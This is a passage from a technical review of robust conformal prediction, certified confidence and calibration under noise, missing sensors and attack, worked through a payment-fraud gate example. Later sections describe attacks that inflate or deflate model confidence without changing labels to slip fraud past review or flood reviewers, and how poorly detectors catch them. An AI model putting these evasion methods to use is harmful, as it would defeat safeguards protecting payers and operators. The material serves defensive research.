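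The defence is *randomized smoothing*. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages their nonconformity scores. The noisy copies of two close images largely overlap, so their average scores can't differ much. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an attack of size at most δ changes Φ⁻¹(average score) by at most δ/σ. The system therefore raises its cut-off by δ/σ on that scale, which keeps the true label in the set if it would have been there without the attack. With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the increase is 0.5, which raises a cut-off of 0.80 to 0.91. A label then needs an average probability of only 0.09 to enter the set, instead of 0.20.

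The proof requires the exact average, but a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) showed in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee does not hold when the estimate is used. Their correction adds an allowance for sampling error to both sides of the comparison. With 256 copies, the allowance is 0.116. In the example, the first allowance raises the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.916, the adjustment for the attack raises it to 0.970, and the second allowance raises it to 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so every label enters the set. In their experiments on three standard image collections, with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels, the corrected sets also contained every label.

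The repaired version of the first theorem did not give useful answers until Yan and colleagues made further changes. They reshaped the scores so that few calibration cases lie close to the cut-off. Together with some retraining and a tighter sampling allowance, this reduced the average set to 2.3 labels out of 10, 18.3 out of 100 and 59.1 out of 1,000.

Later work mostly reduced the computing. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, needed about 150 noisy copies per image for small sets, where earlier methods needed around 10,000. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, got by with one. They apply the bound to the coverage rate itself, running conformal prediction at a target high enough that the worst possible attack still leaves 90%. If the attacker's radius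 equals σ, that target is 98.9%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the average number of labels per set was:

| Attack radius | Noise σ = 0.25 | Noise σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.18 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

More noise enlarges the sets at small radii but keeps them informative at larger ones. The sudden jumps to ten labels probably occur because the calibration set was too small. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.37, the method has to aim for 99.7% coverage, which takes at least 347 calibration cases, and the experiment had about 205. Protection also makes the sets overly cautious when there is no attack. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, they contained the true label for 99% of clean images, although the target was 90%.

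For a gate, the share of sets with a single label matters more than the average set size. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the less compute-intensive of the two models that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested produced sets averaging 14 labels at a radius of only 0.06. About 14% of those sets held at most one label, so a gate that escalated every image without a single-label set would have escalated at least about 86% of the images. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knows in advance which noise the system will add can defeat it.

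*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids sampling by analysing the network directly. Its guarantee covers every change up to the stated size, but Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that methods of this type have worked only for changes about a tenth as large as those smoothing can handle. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) covers only a chosen proportion of changes drawn at random from a known distribution. That may suit sensor noise, but an attacker will look for the changes it leaves uncovered.

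*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, computes the score from a representation that the attacker's available changes leave the same, which makes the guarantee exact. According to the paper, earlier methods all fix the data from which they compute a score and then bound how far an attacker can shift that score. In the payment gate, the paper's approach would mean ignoring any field that the payer fills in. It needs no radius, but the developer has to know which fields an attacker can control, and the gate loses whatever those fields revealed about honest customers.

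### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can't alter new cases may still be able to corrupt the calibration data, for example by reporting false outcomes. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) assumes the attacker alters at most *k* calibration cases, and chooses a cut-off cautious enough to keep the promised coverage.

Suppose the attacker can change three of the 99 scores to any value. At least 90 of the 93 smallest scores in the altered list are then genuine, so the 90th smallest score in the original list can't be larger than the 93rd in the altered list. Using the 93rd as the cut-off restores the 90% guarantee, though the sets become about as large as ordinary sets with a target of 93%. Moving the cut-off up one place for each altered score works for up to nine altered scores. With ten, the cut-off would have to be the 100th score, which doesn't exist, so the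 system would have to return every label.

The harm is small compared with that from an attack on the test inputs. Without any defence, three altered scores can reduce the guarantee only from 90% to 87%. Protecting against five altered cases in 99 also seems to add only about one label to the average set. In one of Zargarbashi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the target from 90% to 95% enlarged the average set from 2.7 labels to 3.7.

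*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) instead divides the calibration data into separate groups, builds a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that appear in a majority of the sets. With eleven groups, five altered cases can corrupt at most five sets, too few for a majority. But small groups make the cut-offs erratic. Splitting 99 cases into eleven groups leaves nine in each, the fewest that can support a 90% target, and each group's cut-off is then its largest score.

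Poisoned *training* data cannot lower coverage as long as the calibration and test cases are clean, because the guarantee holds for any model, but they can make the prediction sets uselessly large. They are more dangerous if the attacker uses them to train the model to fail on cases with a special mark and later adds that mark to his own cases. Those cases no longer resemble the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer applies to them.

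### Missing values

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that filling in missing values preserves overall coverage for any pattern of loss and almost any method of filling them in, provided the calibration records have the same kinds of gaps as the new ones. This guarantee is only an average, so coverage can still be too low for records that lack a particular field. For example, if 90% of records are complete and have 92% coverage, the other 10% can have coverage as low as 72% without bringing the average below 90%.

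Calibrating each pattern of missing fields separately is difficult because ten fields can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, and most of these will have few examples or none. Zaffran and colleagues blank out fields in the calibration data so that complete records can stand in for incomplete ones. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill in the missing calibration values several times and then reweight the data. They prove that coverage holds for each pattern whatever causes the gaps, and report much narrower prediction intervals than earlier methods that also guarantee coverage for each pattern.

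*Beyond Imputation* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee: coverage holds on average over all records that lack a given field. With ten fields, that means ten conditions instead of 1,024. The proof requires that every pattern of gaps can occur and that all records, old and new, come independently from the same distribution. "Any mechanism" therefore covers only mechanisms that were already at work when the developer collected the calibration data, not a cable that breaks later or a thief who starts leaving a field blank on purpose.

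### Certified confidence

A gate with a numerical threshold needs a limit on how far an attacker can move the score. In 2020 Aounon Kumar and colleagues used smoothing to provide one. If *p* is the average confidence over noisy copies of an input, then for any change up to a distance *r* the average stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/σ).

Suppose the payment gate's inputs are all numbers on a common scale, σ is 0.25 and *r* is 0.125. A payment with a smoothed score of 0.95 could have had any score from 0.87 to 0.98 before the attacker altered it. To guarantee that the original score was at least 0.95, the gate must require a score of 0.984, or 0.996 if *r* is 0.25. Every unaltered payment with a score between 0.95 and the new threshold goes to a reviewer. The bound applies only to the score, so if unaltered payments scored 0.95 are legitimate only 90% of the time, certification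 does not correct that error.

Smoothing needs many runs of the model for each case. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that 2,000 runs per image certified 70% of ImageNet predictions against changes of up to 0.14. An attacker limited to changes of that size cannot alter a certified prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong, and only 56% of the images had one that was both certified and correct. The paper's faster check certifies 56% of predictions using one run, or 51 including the runs that choose the label. Its guarantee holds only on average. At most 5% of all inputs may pass the check after an attacker has changed the prediction. If 56% of inputs pass and the full 5% are among them, the attacker has changed about 9% of the approved predictions. Running the full certificate on cases that fail the faster check raises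 the share certified to 72%, at an average of 829 runs per image.

### Certified calibration

Limits on individual scores do not directly show how much calibration can worsen across a whole set of cases. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) found that an attack could raise one unprotected model's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted label, and they set out to bound this deterioration as well.

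They obtained an exact bound for the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The worst attack lowers the confidence of every correct prediction to the bottom of its certified range and raises that of every wrong one to the top. For example, a correct prediction with confidence 0.90 and a certified range of 0.80 to 0.95 normally has a squared difference of 0.01, which rises to 0.04 in the worst case.

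The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound because an attack can move predictions from one bin to another. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically. Such a search can miss the true maximum, so the result is an estimate of the worst case and does not carry the certainty that the word "certified" suggests. For CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training against attacks, and for models with additional training against attacks on calibration, they found:

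| Attack radius | Worst ECE found, ordinary training | Worst ECE found, best additional training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The additional training helps most at large radii, where error remains very high, and it changed results on ImageNet by only 1 to 2%. The figures count only predictions whose label the attacker provably can't change. At a radius of 1.00, these models had provably correct predictions for only 35% to 38% of images.

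### The median of redundant sensors

Smoothing protects against small changes to any part of an input, while redundant sensors protect against changes of any size if only a few sensors are affected. If at most *f* of *n* sensors measuring the same quantity are corrupted, and *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, the median reading always lies within the range of the uncorrupted readings.

To see why, take exactly 2*f* + 1 sensors and suppose the median were higher than every honest reading. Then the median and the *f* readings above it would all be corrupt, which makes *f* + 1 corrupt sensors, one more than the limit. The same argument rules out a median below every honest reading.

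If three honest thermometers read 20.1, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees and an attacker sets two others to 90, the average of the five is 48.2 degrees but the median is 20.4. With only one honest thermometer among three, the median would be 90. Honest sensors must be in the majority, so tolerating each additional corrupt sensor requires two more sensors in total. Even then, the median is only guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest readings. If those range from 15 to 25 degrees because the thermometers are in different places, the attacker can choose where in that range the median falls, which may be enough to move a control system across its threshold.

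In the grid example, the three meters gave only two ways to obtain *x*₁, either directly or by adding the other two readings. Two estimates are not enough to tolerate one corrupted reading, however many meters the control room has elsewhere.

A shared cause of failure defeats the bound by making *f* larger than the designer expected. If each of five sensors fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, at least three fail together about once in 100,000 occasions. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that disables all five, such as a common power supply, ice or a faulty software update, at least three fail together about once in 1,000 occasions. Adding six more sensors of the same kind would hardly change this rate.

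The theorem remains true in such a case, but its condition is not met. A designer relying on it has to make sure that no single cause can affect more than *f* sensors. Five sensors on one power supply all fail if it does, but if they are spread over three supplies, with at most two on each, the median survives the loss of any one supply. The majority vote over groups of calibration data needs the same precaution, because eleven groups offer little protection if all their labels come from one dishonest source.

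### How large is the corruption?

All these guarantees require someone to know the limit in advance. Gendler and colleagues warn that their sets may lose coverage if the attack is larger than assumed or if the clean cases are not exchangeable, and they advise users to check both assumptions. The size of an attack is particularly hard to check because a gate receives only the altered input and cannot measure its distance from the original.

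How much does a wrong guess cost? With the single-sample method, σ = 0.25 and sets designed for a radius of 0.125, the guaranteed coverage falls as follows:

| Actual radius | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 1.00 | 1% |

These are worst cases, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the bound as very conservative, so actual coverage may be much higher. Still, doubling the attacker's budget lowers guaranteed coverage by 12 points, and multiplying the budget by eight removes nearly all of the guarantee. The operator can protect against larger attacks by designing for a larger radius, but as the radius grows, the sets soon contain every label and the gate escalates every case.

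Some assumed limits on corruption are easier to justify than others. An operator may have good reason to believe that an attacker can reach only two of five sealed sensors, or that an outside supplier provided only three of the 99 calibration labels. The operator has no such reason to believe that an attacker will stay within a small distance in pixel values. Researchers choose small radii because people do not notice such small changes, but an attacker need not be subtle if no person will look at the images. Ordinary damage is also much larger than these radii. Brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by 5% of the full scale moves it about 2.8, more than twenty times the radius of 0.125.

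For payments, it is unclear what counts as a small change, such as whether a new delivery address is a larger change than an extra 50 dollars. A thief can also submit a new fraudulent payment instead of altering an existing one, so there is no clean original to which a radius could apply. He breaks exchangeability by choosing which payments arrive, even though he perturbs none of them.

A gate can report how large a change each decision would survive instead of choosing a radius in advance. With σ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.95, a payment with a smoothed score of 0.99 stays above the threshold for any change up to 0.17. A score of 0.999 raises this to 0.36, about an eighth of the distance that the slight brightening moved the image.

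## Experiments with noisy, shifted and missing inputs

Brightening an image slightly moves it far beyond the radii that certificates cover, so researchers need experiments to learn how ordinary damage, not designed to fool the model, affects confidence scores. They usually take a model calibrated on clean data, damage its test inputs in a controlled way or collect new ones from elsewhere, and compare the scores with the outcomes.

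### Corrupted images and scrambled records

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also used 37 million advertising records from Criteo, where the model predicts whether someone will click on an ad. They replaced categorical fields in those records with random values at a fixed rate, to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. This test is the closest of theirs to the payment gate.

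Accuracy fell and calibration worsened with every method as the corruption increased. The table gives the lower and upper quartiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted versions of two of the datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Criteo: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 4.1% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
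| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

Dropout here means running one network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. An ensemble averages the results of independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling worked well on the easier corruptions but left an error of 18% or more on the worst quarter. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of its error was 12.9%, against 5.3% for the ensemble. On the Criteo records, temperature scaling was worse than no correction.

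Recalibration on clean data did not carry over because the temperature stays fixed when the images change. Suppose the developer has set it so that average confidence and accuracy on clean images are both 94%, and fog then reduces accuracy to 70%. To stay calibrated, average confidence would have to fall by 24 points. With a fixed temperature, that can happen only if the network's raw outputs shrink in fog, and the network was not trained to shrink them. An ensemble does have a way to lower confidence, because separately trained networks tend to disagree more about unfamiliar images, and averaging conflicting answers lowers the top score. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave none under medium or heavy damage, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its total size.

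Even ensembles failed badly on one test, which used classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria. Accuracy on those classes was about 80%. When sequences from 60 other classes were mixed in, the best method was right less than 65% of the time among sequences with a confidence of at least 0.9. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore have had a selective error above 35%. The exact figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar sequences, since the classifier can only get those wrong, but an operator would not know that proportion.

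### Shifts that occurred in practice

Many researchers then developed calibration methods using the same artificial corruptions, but a method that does well on blurred photographs may be of little use in a hospital with a new scanner. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. Their test images included mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and retinal photographs from other countries.

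Ensembles that averaged three models were still better calibrated under shift than single models, whatever other method the researchers combined them with. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were also consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that the reason was pretraining, not model size.

The leading specialised methods did less well. Energy-based scaling sets a separate temperature for each image, and density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature based on how far the image is from known examples. Together they had produced the best results on the artificial corruptions. On the natural shifts, energy-based scaling was no better than ordinary temperature scaling once both had the same extra data. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides, and made little difference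 on several other tasks.

The extra data mattered most for single models. The researchers added photographs of textures, about one for every ten calibration images, and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. Fitting the temperature to this mixture improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, although the textures were unrelated to any of them.

Pictures of textures probably help a model that classifies mammograms because they raise the temperature, which lowers all the scores, and any lowering helps a model that is overconfident under shift. This would also explain why the method noticeably worsened calibration on ordinary images on several tasks, and why it often did harm under shift as well in ensembles, where averaging has already lowered the scores. In a two-class gate, raising the temperature has the same effect as raising the threshold, so it also sends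 more ordinary cases to review.

Changes to training had a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 1 with a slightly lower value, with a penalty on very confident outputs. Without recalibration after training, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved it on two. Once they recalibrated the models, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

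### Separating wrong answers from right ones

Lower scores help a gate only if wrong answers receive lower scores than right ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a benchmark called FD-Shifts, comparing thirteen ways of computing a score on six image datasets. The tests used corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and images from new classes. The main measure averages the selective error over all possible thresholds.

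The simplest confidence score, the largest class probability in the network's output (the maximum softmax response), performed best overall. None of the more elaborate methods beat it across the whole range of conditions, though specialised outlier detectors did better on images from very different new classes.

Testing on clean data can lead a developer to choose the wrong confidence score, as results on tissue slides show. DeepGamblers, an alternative to the softmax score, trains the network with an extra option to abstain and uses that option as the score. On slides from the hospitals that supplied the training data, its average selective error was 0.4%, against 1.0% for softmax. On slides from another hospital, it was 21.8%, against 14.3%. Part of this reversal comes from the classifier itself, because DeepGamblers changes how the network learns and its accuracy also fell further.

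The softmax score outperformed the other confidence scores, but all of them were weak. On the slides from the other hospital, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 74%. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 89% to 71%, where 50% would be chance.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding made scores merge in practice. In the standard 32-bit number format, 82% of one large model's scores on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1, which left no way to rank those images. Switching to 64 bits raised the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 86% to 95%. The model's answers were the same in both formats, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

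The 2025 study of natural shifts does not show whether the softmax result still holds, because it measured calibration rather than the ranking of individual cases. FD-Shifts left out ensembles, which Rabanser and Papernot later found to improve ranking most. The softmax result is therefore a good reason to compare any new score with plain softmax, but weak evidence that plain softmax is the best choice today.

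### Experiments that remove a whole sensor

Vehicles and robots often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes an object detector trained with sensor data randomly removed, so that it would learn to work without it. The detector kept 85.2% of its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, with all the cameras switched off, and 67.3% without lidar. The paper cites these results as evidence that the system preserves essential safety margins, but they are not enough to support that claim. They do not show whether the detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which would matter to a planner that brakes only for confident detections.

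*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can give worse results than using the good one alone. Sensor failures and misalignment lowered leading systems' scores by 5 to 16 points on a measure of how well they label a scene. A design that estimates how far to trust each sensor lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, while a strong competitor lost about 5.

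Such designs work only if the trust estimate responds to the fault. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes several weaknesses in its own trust estimate. Under comparable damage, the lidar estimate varies over a wider range than the camera estimate, which makes the two hard to compare. A shift in colour may barely change the estimate, because the image-processing network is largely insensitive to colour. This is harmless unless the fault can change the driving decision without changing the estimate. When the signal is lost completely, the system's overall uncertainty still reflects the planning error, but the system can no longer identify which parts of the scene to trust. The paper suggests adding a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback policy.

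None of these three papers gives calibration error or selective error for the missing-sensor tests, and this seems to be usual. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) reviewed methods for handling a missing data source and found that none of the studies measured whether confidence stayed calibrated. Moayedikia's own system calibrates prediction sets separately for each combination of available sources. On one synthetic problem and three real datasets, the sets contained the correct answer at the target rate for every combination. Separate calibration is more practical here than for records with many fields, because three sources make only seven combinations.

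*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) applies Zaffran and colleagues' approach to whole sources instead of single fields, removing from the calibration cases whatever is missing from the new ones. For models that predict a number with an interval around it, this restores the promised coverage (the share of intervals that contain the truth) and widens the intervals, as it should when there is less information. In the experiment, though, the researchers removed the source from every case regardless of its content. If lidar fails mostly in heavy rain, cases without lidar also have worse camera images, which deleting lidar from dry-weather records does not reproduce. According to the paper, a change in the reasons for missing data requires new calibration data.

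### Scores that fall and scores that stay high

When accuracy drops, the scores may drop with it, so that more cases go to review. They may also stay high, so that the gate passes the additional errors. The difference in cost can be very large. At the payment gate's usual costs, and with reviewers who make no mistakes, 1,000 payments might turn out like this:

| | Passed | Errors among them | Reviewed | Total cost |
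|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 900 | 18 | 100 | 2,300 |
| Damaged inputs, scores fall | 400 | 8 | 600 | 3,800 |
| Damaged inputs, scores stay high | 900 | 180 | 100 | 18,500 |

In the second row, the gate still costs less than the 5,000 it would cost to review everything, provided there are enough reviewers for six times the usual work. In the third row, the reviewers see nothing unusual.

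Both outcomes occurred in a single experiment with a search-and-rescue robot. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the robot's vision models on simulated images of a disaster arena and then on photographs of the real one. The first model labels only the parts of an image where its score exceeds a fixed threshold. It labelled 6.0% of the pixels in simulation but only 1.0% in the photographs, while its accuracy on the labelled pixels that could be checked rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 44.8% to 3.5%, but this measure excludes the 99% of pixels in the photographs that the model did not label. Leaving those pixels unlabelled is safe only if a person or another system deals with them.

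The second model classifies small patches of terrain and always gives an answer. It was right 60.4% of the time in simulation and 58.1% in the photographs, with ECEs of 38.5% and 40.3% respectively. Since its scores were consistently too high, these figures imply an average confidence of about 98% in both settings. At a threshold of 0.95, at least two thirds of the patches from the photographs would have passed.

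Recalibrating the terrain model with simulated data reduced its error on the photographs by 82%. This differs from what Ovadia and colleagues saw with temperature scaling, probably because the terrain model was wrong by almost the same amount in simulation and on the photographs. The first model's scores had changed much more, and temperature scaling fitted in simulation multiplied its error on the photographs by 18.

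The experiments suggest that confidence scores follow accuracy best when the damage is mild, when several independently trained models contribute, or when the developer has calibrated the system with the same input source missing. Scores tend to stay high when a single network receives heavily damaged inputs or a class absent from its training data, or when random but valid-looking values replace real ones. They can also stay high when software fills a gap with a typical value.

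An ECE of 15% can mean that scores are 15 points too low or 15 points too high. Most of these studies report only such averages, and few test a threshold that an operator might use. Jaeger and colleagues did so in one small experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. They used clean images to choose thresholds meant to keep selective error below 15%. Error stayed below this limit on new clean images but exceeded it as corruption increased, although the more cautious thresholds stayed within the limit at higher levels of corruption.

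## Experiments with attackers who manipulate confidence and deferral

Damaged inputs sometimes leave a model's confidence scores too high. An attacker can cause this deliberately without changing any of the model's answers.

### The same answer with a different score

A classifier's answer depends only on which class has the highest score. The model behind the payment gate classifies a payment as legitimate whenever *s* is above 0.5, but the gate passes it only if *s* is at least 0.95. If an attacker raises the score of a fraudulent payment from 0.70 to 0.97, the model still wrongly classifies it as legitimate, but the gate now passes it instead of sending it to a reviewer.

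Suppose the model calls all of the next 1,000 payments legitimate and 40 of them are fraudulent. With reviewers who make no mistakes, an attacker could change the outcome like this:

| | Passed | Frauds among them | Reviewed | Model accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 9 | 100 | 96% | 1,400 |
| Scores of frauds raised | 931 | 40 | 69 | 96% | 4,345 |
| Scores of legitimate payments lowered | 300 | 9 | 700 | 96% | 4,400 |

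Inflated confidence scores suppress escalation and deflated scores flood the review queue, but a dashboard that tracks the model's accuracy shows 96% under both attacks. The flood may also let frauds through. If reviewers can check only 100 payments and the gate releases the rest after a time limit, about 27 of the 31 frauds in the queue get past them. A count of reviews would reveal the flood at once, but inflated scores would be harder to notice because a fall from 100 reviews to 69 could look like a quiet day.

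In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) presented what they believed was the first attack aimed only at a model's confidence. The attack makes small changes to images to lower the model's confidence in correct predictions and raise it in incorrect ones, discarding any change that would alter the predicted label. They tested it on ImageNet against four sources of confidence: the softmax score, ensembles, dropout, and a network trained to abstain. Under the strongest attack on one network, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. In the worst possible case, that network would have more confidence in every wrong prediction than in any right one, and a user who accepted only its most confident 22% of predictions would get only errors.

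An attack that manipulates confidence without altering the label needs smaller changes to the input than one that has to alter it. It can also succeed partially, since each wrong answer that ends up with a higher confidence score than a right one does some harm. Recalibration that preserves the ranking of cases by confidence can't repair the damage.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the scores of likely defaulters, and a monitor of the model's accuracy would show nothing unusual. This argument is weaker for a real lender, which learns outcomes only for the loans it grants and so can measure only selective error, the error rate among those loans. The attack increases selective error, but the lender won't find out until borrowers start to default.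 Emde and colleagues suggest a different motive. If a lender also monitors calibration, an attacker may want to trigger a calibration alarm so that the lender takes its model out of service.

### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks, all of which leave the predicted label alone:

- The *underconfidence* attack lowers every score.
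- The *overconfidence* attack raises every score.
- The *maximum miscalibration* attack lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones.
- The *random confidence* attack moves each score towards a randomly chosen value.

They attacked two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the attention-based Vision Transformer (ViT). Each experiment used 500 test images from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (objects in 101 classes) or a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the main experiments, the attacker could see only the model's outputs and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05, which is about 13 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after each attack.

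| Model and images | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 12.4% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 3.5% | 36.1% | 2.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 2.9% | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4% | 57.2% | 4.3% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
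| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 13.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 2.9% | 51.9% | 45.4% |

The maximum attack on the ResNet took a median of about 42 queries per CIFAR-100 image. Larger versions of both models generally took more queries to attack, but the final damage did not clearly depend on size.

For a gate, the overconfidence attack may be the most dangerous of the four, although it looks harmless in the table and improved ECE in four of the six tests. ECE compares scores with accuracy, so if a model is right 97% of the time, raising all its scores to 100% creates an average gap of only 3 points. The attack raised the ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 99.6%, which means at most 8% of the images can have scored below 0.95. A gate with that threshold would have passed nearly all of them, with a selective error probably close to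 the model's full error rate of 12%.

How high could an attacker push ECE? Obadinma and colleagues prove that the limit is 1 − *q*/*K*, where *q* is the model's accuracy and *K* the number of classes. The proof considers right and wrong answers separately:

1. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − *q* of the cases. The attacker can raise their confidence to 1 while their accuracy is 0, a gap of 1.
2. Right answers make up the remaining share *q*. Their confidence can't fall below 1/*K*, because some other class would then have a higher score and the label would change. Their accuracy is 1, so the gap is at most 1 − 1/*K*.
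3. The weighted sum is (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − 1/*K*) = 1 − *q*/*K*.

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the limit is 1 − 0.881/100, or 99.1%. The attack reached 60.6%, partly because the researchers stopped it after 1,000 steps. The payment gate has only two classes, so with an accuracy of 96% the limit is 52%. Even at this lower limit, every right answer has a score of about 0.5 and every wrong one a score of 1, so the gate would send all the payments the model had judged correctly to review and automatically decide only those the model had got wrong.

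The maximum attack requires the attacker to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv consider this need for true labels a weakness of their own attack for large-scale use. Knowing the labels added little in the ResNet test, where lowering every score already raised ECE to 54.0%. In Emde and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, by contrast, an attack that used true labels raised calibration error to 47.2%, while one that only lowered confidence in the predicted label raised it to 25.2%. In fraud, the requirement is hardly an obstacle, because fraudsters know which payments they made.

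### Why lowering confidence took fewer queries

Obadinma and colleagues also compared the two directions on images whose confidence was already close to 90%. On CIFAR-100, lowering the ResNet's confidence by ten points took an average of 8.5 queries, while the attempt to raise it by ten took 36.5. For the ViT, the averages were 20 and 884. The same pattern appeared on all three datasets and, less strongly, for images that started near 80%. (In the main experiments, the overconfidence attack often finished after a single query, but only because most images already had very high confidence.)

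They did not test why the two directions differ, but the way odds change with the score probably explains part of it. Lowering a score from 0.90 to 0.80 reduces its odds from 9 to 4, a factor of 2.25, while raising it to 0.99 increases the odds from 9 to 99, a factor of 11. Starting from 0.80, the factors are 1.7 for lowering the score to 0.70 and 2.25 for raising it to 0.90, which fits the smaller difference in queries. Lowering the top score may also be easier because an attacker can do it by strengthening any of the other classes, whereas raising it means weakening all of them together.

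This asymmetry gives the payment gate little protection. A thief whose payment scores 0.90 needs to raise the score only to 0.95, not 0.99. That multiplies the odds by 2.1, from 9 to 19, which is a slightly smaller change than lowering the score to 0.80 would require.

### Detection and defence

Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors of altered images, measuring how often each rated an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so that 50% is chance. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored 90%, 99.8% and 100% against an ordinary attack, which tries to change the label, but 55%, 89% and 72% against the maximum miscalibration attack. One detector was close to chance on all three datasets when the attack raised confidence. It scored 94% or more when the attacker had full access to the model and used a different method, so the difficulty of detection depends on how the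 attacker finds the changes as well as on the goal.

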